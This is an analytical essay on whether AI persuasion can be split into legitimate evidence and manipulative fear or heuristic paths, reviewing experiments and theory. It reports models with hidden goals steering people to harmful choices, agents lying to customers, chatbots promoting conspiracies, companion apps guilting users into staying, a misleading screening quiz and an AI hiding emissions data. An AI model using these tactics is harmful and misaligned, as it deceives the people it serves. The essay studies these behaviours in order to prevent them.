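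It is less clear whether conversation itself makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring messages to the reader nor using interaction to make people think was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. One possible explanation is that a long conversation leaves room for more claims, whether or not it makes people think harder.

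### Taking the facts out

A more direct test is to remove the facts and keep the rest of the conversation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conspiracy theories. American adults described a theory they believed and why they believed it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds. In earlier experiments by the same team, such dialogues had reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are unusually large effects for this kind of belief.

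The first of the new experiments put 1,290 people in eight conditions. One kept the original dialogue, two varied how the researchers measured belief, and each of the other five changed one feature of the dialogue:

- the model told people nothing new about its aim but had instructions to inform them instead of persuading them
- the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds
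- they presented the exchange as a debate
- the model's replies were about half as long
- the model had to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false.

Only the condition without facts substantially reduced the effect. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect in that condition. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single tailored message with no dialogue also worked.

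This is close to the separable effect a developer would want to measure, because the researchers changed what the model said and didn't have to manipulate anyone's feelings. Most of the effect depended on the facts, and a model that only tried to inform people did about as well as one that tried to persuade them. This is the best evidence so far that AI can influence people mainly through the evidence path.

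The experiment by Costello and colleagues doesn't show that tone adds nothing. Most of the altered conditions had about 130 people each, and they chose the sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed it if rapport or emotion contributed a fifth. Rapport might also help only when a model presents facts, just as reassurance in some fear appeals worked only alongside a threat. Removing the facts would then also remove the benefit of rapport.

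People might also have believed the facts because they came from an AI, which would bring in the heuristic path. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a test in which 955 people talked to the same kind of model, labeled either as an AI tool or as a human expert. The conversations reduced belief by similar amounts under both labels, so the effect doesn't depend on people thinking they are talking to a machine. But a human expert is also an authority, and the experiment had no condition with an unqualified stranger, so it doesn't rule out trust in authority as a cause.

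The source does sometimes matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued with people who held a common economic misconception, defending the consensus view among economists. Its instructions stayed the same, but it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A developer couldn't simply label people's reaction a bias, since discounting a partisan source is often sensible.

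Flattery seems to change opinions less than one might expect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and Lang, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model about feminism. When the model argued for or against feminism, their opinions moved in the direction of its arguments. Its sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with changes in opinion. However, the model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, which left few without flattery for comparison.

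Content that works through the evidence path doesn't have to be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that GPT-4o with its safeguards removed could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it could lower it. The standard version raised belief nearly as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories.

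### Getting people to act

These experiments all measured opinions, but the health app is rewarded when people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, for causes including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 people, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, respectively, compared with neutral conversations.

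Information was again effective at changing opinions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. Getting people to commit in stages raised it by 20.6 points, helping them plan how to act raised it by 21.2, and letting the model combine all the other strategies raised it by 23.7.

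Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more, with correlations of about 0.86 in both experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance. The first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second only eight strategies, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but one as strong as that for opinions would probably have shown up.

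The experiment doesn't identify which path produced the signatures. The researchers asked people afterwards how strongly they had experienced the mechanism each strategy targeted, such as emotion or planning. Strategies generally activated their own mechanism most, so the instructions seem to have worked. Yet all the strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, despite their different targets. Something they shared, such as a chatbot asking for a signature after several minutes of conversation, may account for most of the increase. Such a request is neither evidence nor an emotion, and agreeing to it isn't obviously a heuristic.

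Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the cause, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who had. People who already favour nuclear disarmament may need only an occasion to sign a petition, not new facts. Similarly, many users of the health app may already believe in screening. If so, an app rewarded only for new evidence would gain little by reminding them to book, even though a reminder may be all they need.

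### Telling a model to manipulate

Google DeepMind researchers tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that favoured one option, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other.

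Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model in the conversations had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. This more than threefold increase had no detectable effect on people's policy opinions or on whether they would sign a petition or donate.

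The results differed on the other topics. On investments, the instruction to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing preferences, but it made no difference to how many reversed them or invested their own bonus. On health, it led more people to switch to the supplement the model was promoting. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures. So a developer can't assume extra manipulative cues are harmless elsewhere just because they had no detectable effect on opinions about policy.

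Akbulut and colleagues then examined which cues correlated with changes in beliefs and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in both. Turning people against an outside group and making them doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in beliefs. The model chose when to use each cue, so these correlations could have several explanations. For example, it may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting its arguments, which would make fear look ineffective. That seems more likely than fear appeals actually backfiring, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which they reliably did.

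*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 233 people considered hypothetical dilemmas about money or emotional problems. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. Some people talked to an assistant that tried to help them. Others talked to one that secretly promoted a harmful option, either with or without a list of established psychological manipulation strategies.

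| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the assistant with only a hidden goal. The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched, which suggests that developers can't prevent this kind of harm by keeping such lists out of a system's instructions. Emotion may still have mattered, because the assistant without a list could also flatter people or play on their fears, and the researchers didn't test a version that could use only facts.

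Most participants also found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial dilemmas, 86.8% found the assistant with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the helpful assistant. Asking users whether they feel manipulated would therefore miss much of the manipulation, whichever path it took.

### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye, with GPT-4o playing the user in 1,200 short conversations. Five used guilt, neediness or similar tactics in 37.4% of their replies, while the sixth, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never did.

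In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot sent one of six replies at random, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Average time until the user left | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Mentions that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
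| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the differences show that the replies kept people talking. None of the replies gave users a reason to think staying would benefit them. This is the clearest case among these experiments of influence that doesn't depend on weighing evidence.

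De Freitas and colleagues asked people how curious, angry, guilty or entertained the chatbot's reply made them feel. In their analysis, curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot had one more thing to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, perhaps because people were writing back to complain. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither the extra messages nor the extra time, even after replies that seem designed to cause guilt.

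People rated these feelings after the conversation, so someone who had stayed for five minutes might have inferred that they were curious. The researchers also didn't randomise the feelings, so an unmeasured factor could have caused both the feelings and the longer stays. Their reading of 250 conversations suggests that politeness, a mechanism they hadn't included, may have kept people talking when guilt didn't. In 42.8% of the conversations, people replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot while repeating that they had to go.

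To block these effects, a developer would first have to classify them. If the affect path contains only fear and guilt, the most effective reply in the table keeps its full score. Curiosity could go on the affect path because it is a feeling, or on the evidence path because it is a wish to learn something. Putting it on the evidence path would reward an app for hinting at information it doesn't have.

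These results are compatible with the ones on politics and conspiracy theories. Those disputes involve a lot of public evidence that most people have never seen, and a language model can find the parts that bear on a particular person's reasons. There is no comparable body of evidence about whether to chat for another minute. Booking a screening falls in between, because users may lack facts about the disease, but they also have to overcome dread or get round to making an appointment. A developer can't use an experiment on one of these decisions to work out how much influence takes each path in another.

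### A simulated person made of beliefs

To train a system on the split objective, a developer needs a simulated person whose mental variables respond to messages. The closest working example is PersuasionTrace. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to study how beliefs change during a conversation. PersuasionTrace records how much people agree with a proposition after every message and includes a simulated person to compare with them.

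The simulated person is a Bayesian network like the one Jern and colleagues used for the death penalty. One node is a proposition, such as "Social media are making people stupid". The other nodes, between three and four on average, are beliefs that bear on it. In this example, the belief that social media feeds shorten attention spans supports the belief that short attention spans and misinformation harm cognitive performance, which supports the proposition.

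One language model wrote the beliefs and drew the arrows. A second estimated how likely a random American adult was to give each combination of true-or-false answers, and Moore and colleagues calculated the network's probabilities from these estimates. They did this for 27 propositions.

A language model then splits each message into at most five claims or appeals, and scores each one for the beliefs it targets, the direction it pushes them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. Next, the network updates its beliefs, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

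The middle step uses a simple formula. Let $r$ be how relevant an appeal is to a belief, from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be how strongly it supports the persuader's goal, where 0.5 is neutral. Let $\phi$ be its force, which depends on its rhetoric and on how susceptible the simulated person is to rhetoric of that kind. The update uses

$$f=\frac{\phi}{3}\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad u=2(p-0.5).$$

A positive $u$ multiplies the odds that the belief is true by $1+fu$, and a negative $u$ divides them by $1+f|u|$. The change then passes along the arrows to the proposition.

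In an example with invented scores, a persuader cites a study on attention spans, with $\phi=1.5$, $r=0.8$ and $p=0.9$. Then $f=0.4$ and $u=0.8$, so the odds of the belief rise by a factor of 1.32 and its probability moves from 0.50 to 0.57. If the person has a 0.66 chance of accepting the proposition when they hold this belief and a 0.34 chance when they don't, the probability that they agree moves from 0.50 to 0.52.

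Now suppose the persuader tells an upsetting story about a teenager who can no longer finish a book. Moore and colleagues made each simulated person susceptible to only one kind of rhetoric. If this person responds to emotion, and the story has the same force, relevance and direction as the study, it changes the same belief by the same amount and reaches the proposition through the same arrow.

PersuasionTrace scores messages for emotion and authority, but its simulated person has no node for either. Both only affect how strongly a message influences beliefs. The simulator therefore can't hold fear at its default value or let fear affect a choice without changing beliefs. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on beliefs and leaves out many social and emotional mechanisms, such as trust in a relationship or threats to someone's identity.

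A developer could nearly block the affect path by setting the simulated person's susceptibility to emotion to zero. That would discount appeals based on how a language model labels their wording. Like labelling every white coat a heuristic cue, this approach can discount useful information, because an upsetting sentence may also tell people something they need to know.

### What a lifelike simulation leaves open

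Moore and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the changes in belief, and rate how human the persuaded party seemed from 0 to 100. Their network scored 81.3 and real people 80.0. A plain language model playing the part scored 64.7, and one that could read a description of the network but didn't use its updates scored 64.2.

A persuader that just repeated that the proposition was true or false moved the plain language models more than GPT-5's arguments did, but moved the network less. In one case, repetition took a plain model's belief from 0.03 to 0.92. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by how far they moved each simulated person, the repetitive one came first or second with the two language models and last with the network. The network therefore also has a practical advantage, since a system trained on the plain models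 could learn to repeat itself.

The score measures whether a conversation looks human to a language model, so a score slightly above the human one doesn't mean that the simulation resembles people more than people do. The judge received the conversation and the ratings, but not the network that produced them, so the results are not evidence about whether the network's nodes match anything inside a real person.

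A second test came closer to measuring the internal variables, because 84 people also rated the related beliefs before and after conversations about social media and stupidity. Moore and colleagues started each simulation from a real person's beliefs, then compared the simulation's final beliefs with that person's. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both language models, which have no explicit beliefs inside them. Predicting from another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The network's advantage is tiny, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot.

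Even a model that matched these ratings perfectly could have the wrong paths. Suppose that after the story about the teenager, someone's belief that feeds shorten attention spans rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and their agreement with the proposition rises from 0.50 to 0.60. In the network, the first change causes the second. In a rival model, the story alarms the person, alarm makes them agree with the proposition, and they then adjust their belief about attention spans to justify it. Both models give the same ratings after every message. But if the developer holds alarm at its default value, the story still raises agreement to 0.60 in the network, while agreement stays at 0.50 in the rival model. A system would therefore get credit for telling the story only if the developer used the network.

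Data on how people responded to different kinds of rhetoric don't settle which model is better. In 32 conversations between people and GPT-5, messages that stressed the speaker's credibility were associated with less persuasion, and Moore and colleagues found the same in 750 older dialogues. Logic and emotion showed no clear association with persuasion in either set. In the 84 conversations about social media, however, people whose beliefs changed a lot tended to have received more emotional messages. Each GPT-5 message was limited to 300 characters, which left little room for the dense facts that Hackenburg and colleagues found so persuasive.

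Researchers could use PersuasionTrace to collect some of the missing data. After each message, they could ask people how afraid they are and what they believe, while varying the facts and the tone separately. If fear changed first and beliefs followed, the rival model would become more plausible. But Moore and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking people about their beliefs may itself change the answers, and people who have to keep rating their fear may start to reason about it.

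## What can an agent do through the paths that stay open?

Suppose the graph is correct, the simulated person behaves like a real one, and the system earns reward only for influencing people through their appraisal of evidence. The system can still steer people by choosing which evidence they get.

### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone can achieve by choosing what evidence to gather. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant and cares only about reaching the right verdict. Before seeing any evidence, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if her estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full results. The judge knows exactly how he designed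 the investigation, and why.

Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. A perfect test would lead her to convict the 30 defendants in every 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.3\times1}{0.3\times1+0.7\times\frac37}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5.$$

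That is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's test | 60 | 70 |

The judge reasons perfectly and nobody lies to her, but her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had seen no evidence.

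The judge's average belief stays at 0.3, since she ends up at 0.5 in 60 cases and at 0 in the other 40. But her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches 0.5. The prosecutor loses nothing by convincing her that 40 defendants are certainly innocent, because she would have acquitted them anyway. He also wastes no evidence making her more confident than a conviction requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can generally gain in this way if the receiver wouldn't otherwise do what the sender wants and a slight change in belief wouldn't change what the receiver does.

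The health app could do the same with a risk quiz. Suppose 30 users in 100 need screening, and users book if they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. A misleading quiz that flags those 30 and another 30 who don't need screening gets 60 bookings, while an accurate quiz gets 30. If the result causes no fear and contains no heuristic cue, the split objective scores the misleading quiz at 0.6 and the accurate one at 0.3. The app would choose the misleading quiz even if every user could read how it worked. Users who wrongly assumed the quiz was accurate would be even easier to steer, because the app could flag all of them.

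The size of the gain depends on what the developer rewards. The app gains because it is rewarded for bookings, and each user either books or doesn't. If its reward instead rose in proportion to each user's belief that they need screening, no quiz could raise its average reward with users who reason like the judge.

### Language models that learn to persuade this way

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned this theory into a training environment. They took claims from four collections of human debates and had one language model, the sender, try to persuade another, the receiver, of each claim. The receiver rated each claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. As the sender, DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver's rating by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points with three rounds of messages. GPT-4o moved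 it by 0.06 and 0.62 points.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 2,700 examples, with the receiver's change of view as the reward. The sender's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Its gain also rose, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, against another developer's model that was not used in training, so what it had learned was not specific to one receiver.

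It is less clear that the sender learned selective disclosure. The reward rose by the same amount for each step on the scale, which is close to the case where a sender can't gain on average from a well-informed Bayesian. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from ordinary persuasion of receivers that reason imperfectly, as Cheng and You acknowledge language models do. They cite as evidence of strategic disclosure that stronger models varied their messages more as a conversation went on, but this could also mean that those models repeated themselves less. Cheng and You also found that senders of all sizes relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of a proposal. At least the appeals to evidence would earn credit on the evidence path.

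The prosecutor's strategy works because the judge knows how he designed the test. A chatbot usually can't show its user any such design, so He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had the persuader describe its own honesty. For example, a car seller might tell a buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller will lie about it and a 20% chance the seller will admit it. If the buyer thinks there is a 45% chance that the car is good, then hearing that it is good should raise this to

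$$\frac{0.45}{0.45+0.55\times0.8}=0.51.$$

He and colleagues tested this mostly on other language models. When the persuader knew the other side's prior beliefs and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98% of the time by spelling out such calculations and 56% with emotional appeals and other classical rhetoric. Fine-tuning a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) on about 1,700 successful examples raised its success rate from 51% to 95%. The advantage was much smaller when the persuader had to work out beliefs and payoffs from the scenario. DeepSeek-V3.1 then succeeded 87% of the time with explicit calculations, 96% with the same logic in everyday language, and 86% with rhetoric.

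Nothing forces the persuader to be honest as often as it claims, though. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law guarantees an honest report, but He and colleagues chose the stated probabilities to be as persuasive as possible. If a buyer believes the 20% figure, they are reasoning correctly from a number that the seller may have made up.

AI agents that act for people may be open to the same kind of steering (*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, 2026), so having an assistant assess evidence wouldn't necessarily protect its user.

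### Manipulation with good reasons

A system trained to increase bookings selects reasons only by their effect on bookings. The philosopher Claudia Mills described manipulators similarly, as people who care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. She concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin (2014) points out in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that a good reason may work just as well, in which case a manipulator will use it.

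Gorin's first example is a politician, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones regularly quotes Scripture in speeches but doubts that God exists. The voters infer that Jones shares their values, which gives them a reason to vote for him. Gorin considers this manipulation, yet it doesn't bypass the voters' reasoning. The plan would fail if they couldn't draw the inference. A system that did the same would earn full credit on the evidence path.

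One could answer that Jones still interferes with the voters' reasoning by giving them a false belief about himself. Gorin therefore adds another candidate, Green, whose only real aim is to cut greenhouse gases. Green can't win on that platform, so she uses polls to find out what voters want, adopts those policies and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that the policies are the right ones. Green's voters have good reasons for their choice and act on them, but most of them oppose the climate measures she enacts after winning.

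Green kept her voters from weighing the fact that mattered most to her own plans. Some people won't agree that this is manipulation, since candidates often choose popular positions and her voters got policies worth having. The example is a problem for the split objective either way, because the objective depends on how a message affects a person and not on what the sender is using it for.

In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To prepare, they spend that time giving the friend sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. They then have to leave the country, so they never tell the lie. Gorin argues that they were manipulating the friend all along, even though everything they said was true. A system rewarded over many conversations could have a similar incentive to build trust with accurate information and use that trust later.

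### Side effects in a simulated recommender

Systems can also change people in ways that earn no reward. Farquhar and colleagues separate these side effects from changes the system has an incentive to cause, using a recommender simulation from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user, ten types of article and a population of small neural networks that recommend articles. A network earns a reward of 1 for each click. Clicking makes users more loyal, so they turn up more often, and seeing a topic makes users more interested in it. Every ten steps, the simulation replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best.

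This copying favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable, because such users are easier to serve later. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive by changing how they scored networks for copying. They calculated each score as if users' preferences had followed a default course, and tried three defaults:

- preferences stay as they were at the start
- preferences develop as they would under random recommendations
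- each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three methods of removing the incentive reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the second doing slightly better. The recommendations were about as accurate as before. Users' loyalty, which the researchers hadn't treated as delicate, changed as much as it had under ordinary training. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

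But preferences drifted even when a program recommended articles at random. The simulation makes users like whatever they see, so no recommender can leave them unchanged. An accurate recommender also speeds up the drift by showing people the same topics repeatedly. Preferences in the simulation are therefore not stable in the sense that the method requires. The simulation assumes this instability, so we can't use the result to estimate how much real recommenders change people. It does show that a system can keep changing a delicate state after training has removed every incentive to do so.

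A health app could have this problem even if it used only the evidence path. For example, its accurate weekly statistics could make an anxious user a little more anxious each time.

### Influence without an incentive

In *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman describe how a system's side effects could push a variable in one direction as consistently as if the system were trying to.

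One example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons and uses an AI to choose opponents for new players. If the AI picks a skilled opponent with a flashy, expensive weapon, the new player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To prevent this, the developer scores each choice of opponent by what the player would have bought with their original opinion of the weapons.

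Blocking manipulation this way sometimes works. Suppose a plain sword costs $5 and a flashy sword costs $20, and the player knows at first that they are equally good. A player with that original opinion buys the plain sword whichever one the opponent carries. Both opponents score $5, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the flashy sword.

Now suppose the $20 weapon is a mace. A player who watches an opponent use it forms an inflated opinion of maces but also learns how to fight with one. The developer blocks the player's opinion and leaves the skill open. In the records, however, the opinion and the skill always appear together, so the AI has no examples of players who can use a mace but still think it no better than a sword. It has to guess what such a player would buy. The mace-wielding opponent scores $5 if the AI attributes past purchases to opinion, but $20 if it attributes them to skill,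 in which case the AI keeps inflating players' opinions of maces.

Both guesses fit the data. In either case, the diagram has no path from opinion to reward, so the AI has no control incentive on opinion. The cause is what Armstrong and Gorman call mutual information, meaning that knowing a player's skill tells you something about their opinion, so a training system can use one as a stand-in for the other.

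In the comments, one of the researchers behind control incentives agreed that a system may influence a variable as a side effect even when it has no incentive to control it. A reply argued that the danger goes beyond side effects because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. This seems right about systems that learn from records. It makes little difference to the people affected whether the AI inflates their opinions because it gains from doing so or because its model does not distinguish two things that always occur together.

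The health app could make the same mistake with facts that both persuade and frighten people, by crediting appraisal with what fear did.

### Weaknesses that nobody labelled

A developer who blocks heuristic cues has to list them first, but an early experiment showed that an optimiser can find ways to influence people without such a list. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second AI, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices, and had the adversary play against real people.

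In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to get them to favour one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each, so someone who chose at random would find the squares equally good. Yet the 157 people who played against the adversary chose its target 70% of the time.

The agent did this through timing, using habits that nobody had told it about. It tended to reward the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to assign the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to choose that one. Once someone had settled on the target, it rewarded them only now and then and saved the rest for later. Some players tended to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the agent placed the other square's rewards on exactly those turns.

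Every smiley face was a real reward, and the players learned from what they saw, so a developer drawing the split graph could easily have put this kind of learning on the evidence path. The players made a mistake by not considering that the rewards might depend on their habits, but a list of well-known biases wouldn't include that mistake.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key for most shapes and hold back for a few. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, and this raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. The other was an investment game. People chose how much money to entrust to the adversary, the experimenters tripled it, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained only to maximise its own earnings was generous at first, then returned less and less, and kept everything in the last round, which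 is roughly the plan of Gorin's would-be liar. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, used the same methods to produce fairer outcomes.

These were simple games with small stakes, and the networks that modelled people had at most ten units. Researchers have since used the same method in a setting closer to advice. They modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to move people towards particular decisions. This worked, and people often noticed nothing unusual about the explanations.

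### What else training needs

Removing the strongest incentives to manipulate people can still help. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in a row and loses the user as soon as they ignore one. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

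| Sequence | Expected clicks | Score with the change in taste blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent changes the user's tastes to double its clicks, while the path-specific agent shows cat posts. The path-specific agent would still influence users if every available post changed their opinions, but it wouldn't give up clicks now to change those opinions.

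An ordinary agent could use the prosecutor's test too, so the split objective doesn't create that problem either. But it may make the problem more pressing, because once the agent gets no reward for frightening people, choosing which evidence to show is one of the few ways left to get more bookings.

An obvious addition is to train the agent to be honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models as customer-service agents. It first checked that each model knew what a customer was owed, then gave the model a business reason to deny it. Without being told to lie, the models lied in about a quarter of cases on average, from never for GPT-5.5 to over half the time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fine-tuning on honest conversations significantly lowered the rate in the models that received it.

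Among the 11 models that lied most, lies also succeeded more often with trusting customers (about 58%) than with distrustful ones (about 18%). The direction of the effect isn't surprising, because the customers were simulated and the researchers had designed the trusting ones to check less.

That test counts something as a lie only if the agent makes a false claim. A rule against inaccurate statements, like the instruction that made chatbots much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, has the same limit. The prosecutor would pass any test of this kind. A broader rule against creating false impressions would catch Jones, who misleads voters about his faith, but not the prosecutor, whose judge has no false beliefs about the test. Developers still can't rely on users to enforce honesty, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless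 it is truth constrained* that people rated a chatbot as more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

Stopping the prosecutor takes a rule about which evidence people get, which we could call balance. For example, the developer could subtract a penalty $c$ for every user who books without needing to. If the quiz wrongly flags a share $q$ of the 70 users who don't need screening, and $q$ is no more than 3/7, the score per 100 users is

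$$30+70q(1-c).$$

When $c$ is less than 1, the app still does best by flagging as many of them as it can. When $c$ is greater than 1, it does best with an accurate quiz. A clinic might be able to apply this penalty, because it eventually learns who needed screening. Nobody can calculate it for political opinions, where people disagree about which conclusions are mistaken. Giving both sides equal space isn't a general solution either, because it makes a weak case look as good as a strong one. In some settings the developer can take the choice away from the system, for instance by having doctors design the quiz and limiting the app to explaining the results.

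A developer can also limit how hard the system optimises. Hackenburg and colleagues found that choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies made chatbots slightly less accurate, and a system that can search millions of messages has far more chances to find one that works for a bad reason. The developer could have the system choose among a few messages doctors have written, or give it no extra reward once bookings reach the number of users who need screening.

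Such limits matter more because the split objective requires a simulated person. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary trained against a similar simulation, a model of human choice, for at least 100,000 steps before it played against people. It got the model to choose its target 76% of the time and real people 70% of the time, so most of what it learned carried over. If a simulation is good enough to score messages accurately, a system can also use it to search for people's weaknesses. Restricting the number of messages the system can try on the simulation makes that search harder, but it also makes the system less likely to find the clearest explanation.

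## Can the line be drawn without a model of the mind's parts?

Several other methods aim to curb manipulation without a causal graph of the person. A developer can penalise large changes in what people want, ask people in advance whether they welcome a change, or write rules about messages. Lawmakers can ban techniques that do serious harm, and an interface can warn users about a chatbot's tactics. Experts disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so these methods have no agreed standard to apply. Most of them still need somebody to decide whether a message appeals to reason or exploits a weakness, and those that don't can't distinguish informing people from manipulating them.

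### Penalising change

Micah Carroll, a co-author of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and colleagues have proposed training recommenders with a penalty for moving users' preferences far from a baseline. A model trained on records of past users predicts how recommendations would shift those preferences. It has to predict where preferences end up, but not whether evidence, fear or habit moved them there.

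In the original screening example, 20% of users booked after the plain reminder, 50% after the statistics and 60% after the frightening story. Suppose the developer treats any rise above 20% as a change in what users want, and subtracts $\lambda$ times that rise. If $b$ is the booking rate, a message scores

$$b-\lambda(b-0.2).$$

The story scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the plain reminder does when $\lambda$ is above 1. No value of $\lambda$ puts the statistics first. Subtracting twice the square of the rise would, at 0.32 against 0.28 for the story, but only because the statistics persuade fewer people. If the statistics had persuaded 60% and the story 50%, the same penalty would favour the story.

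The critic who doubted that beliefs can be divided into safe and delicate parts describes a welcome change that an AI might resist. Shareholders have told an AI to run their company for profit, but they would also want lower emissions if they learned how much the company contributes to global warming. The AI hides the emissions data so that its instructions stay the same. A penalty for changing the shareholders' preferences would give it another reason to hide the data. The developer could set the baseline at what the shareholders would want if they were well informed, but would then have to decide which changes come from being informed. The penalty was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

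The penalty also requires data on how preferences shift. Recommender companies have this data for clicks, but nobody has it for most beliefs, and collecting it could mean exposing people to the manipulation the developer wants to prevent.

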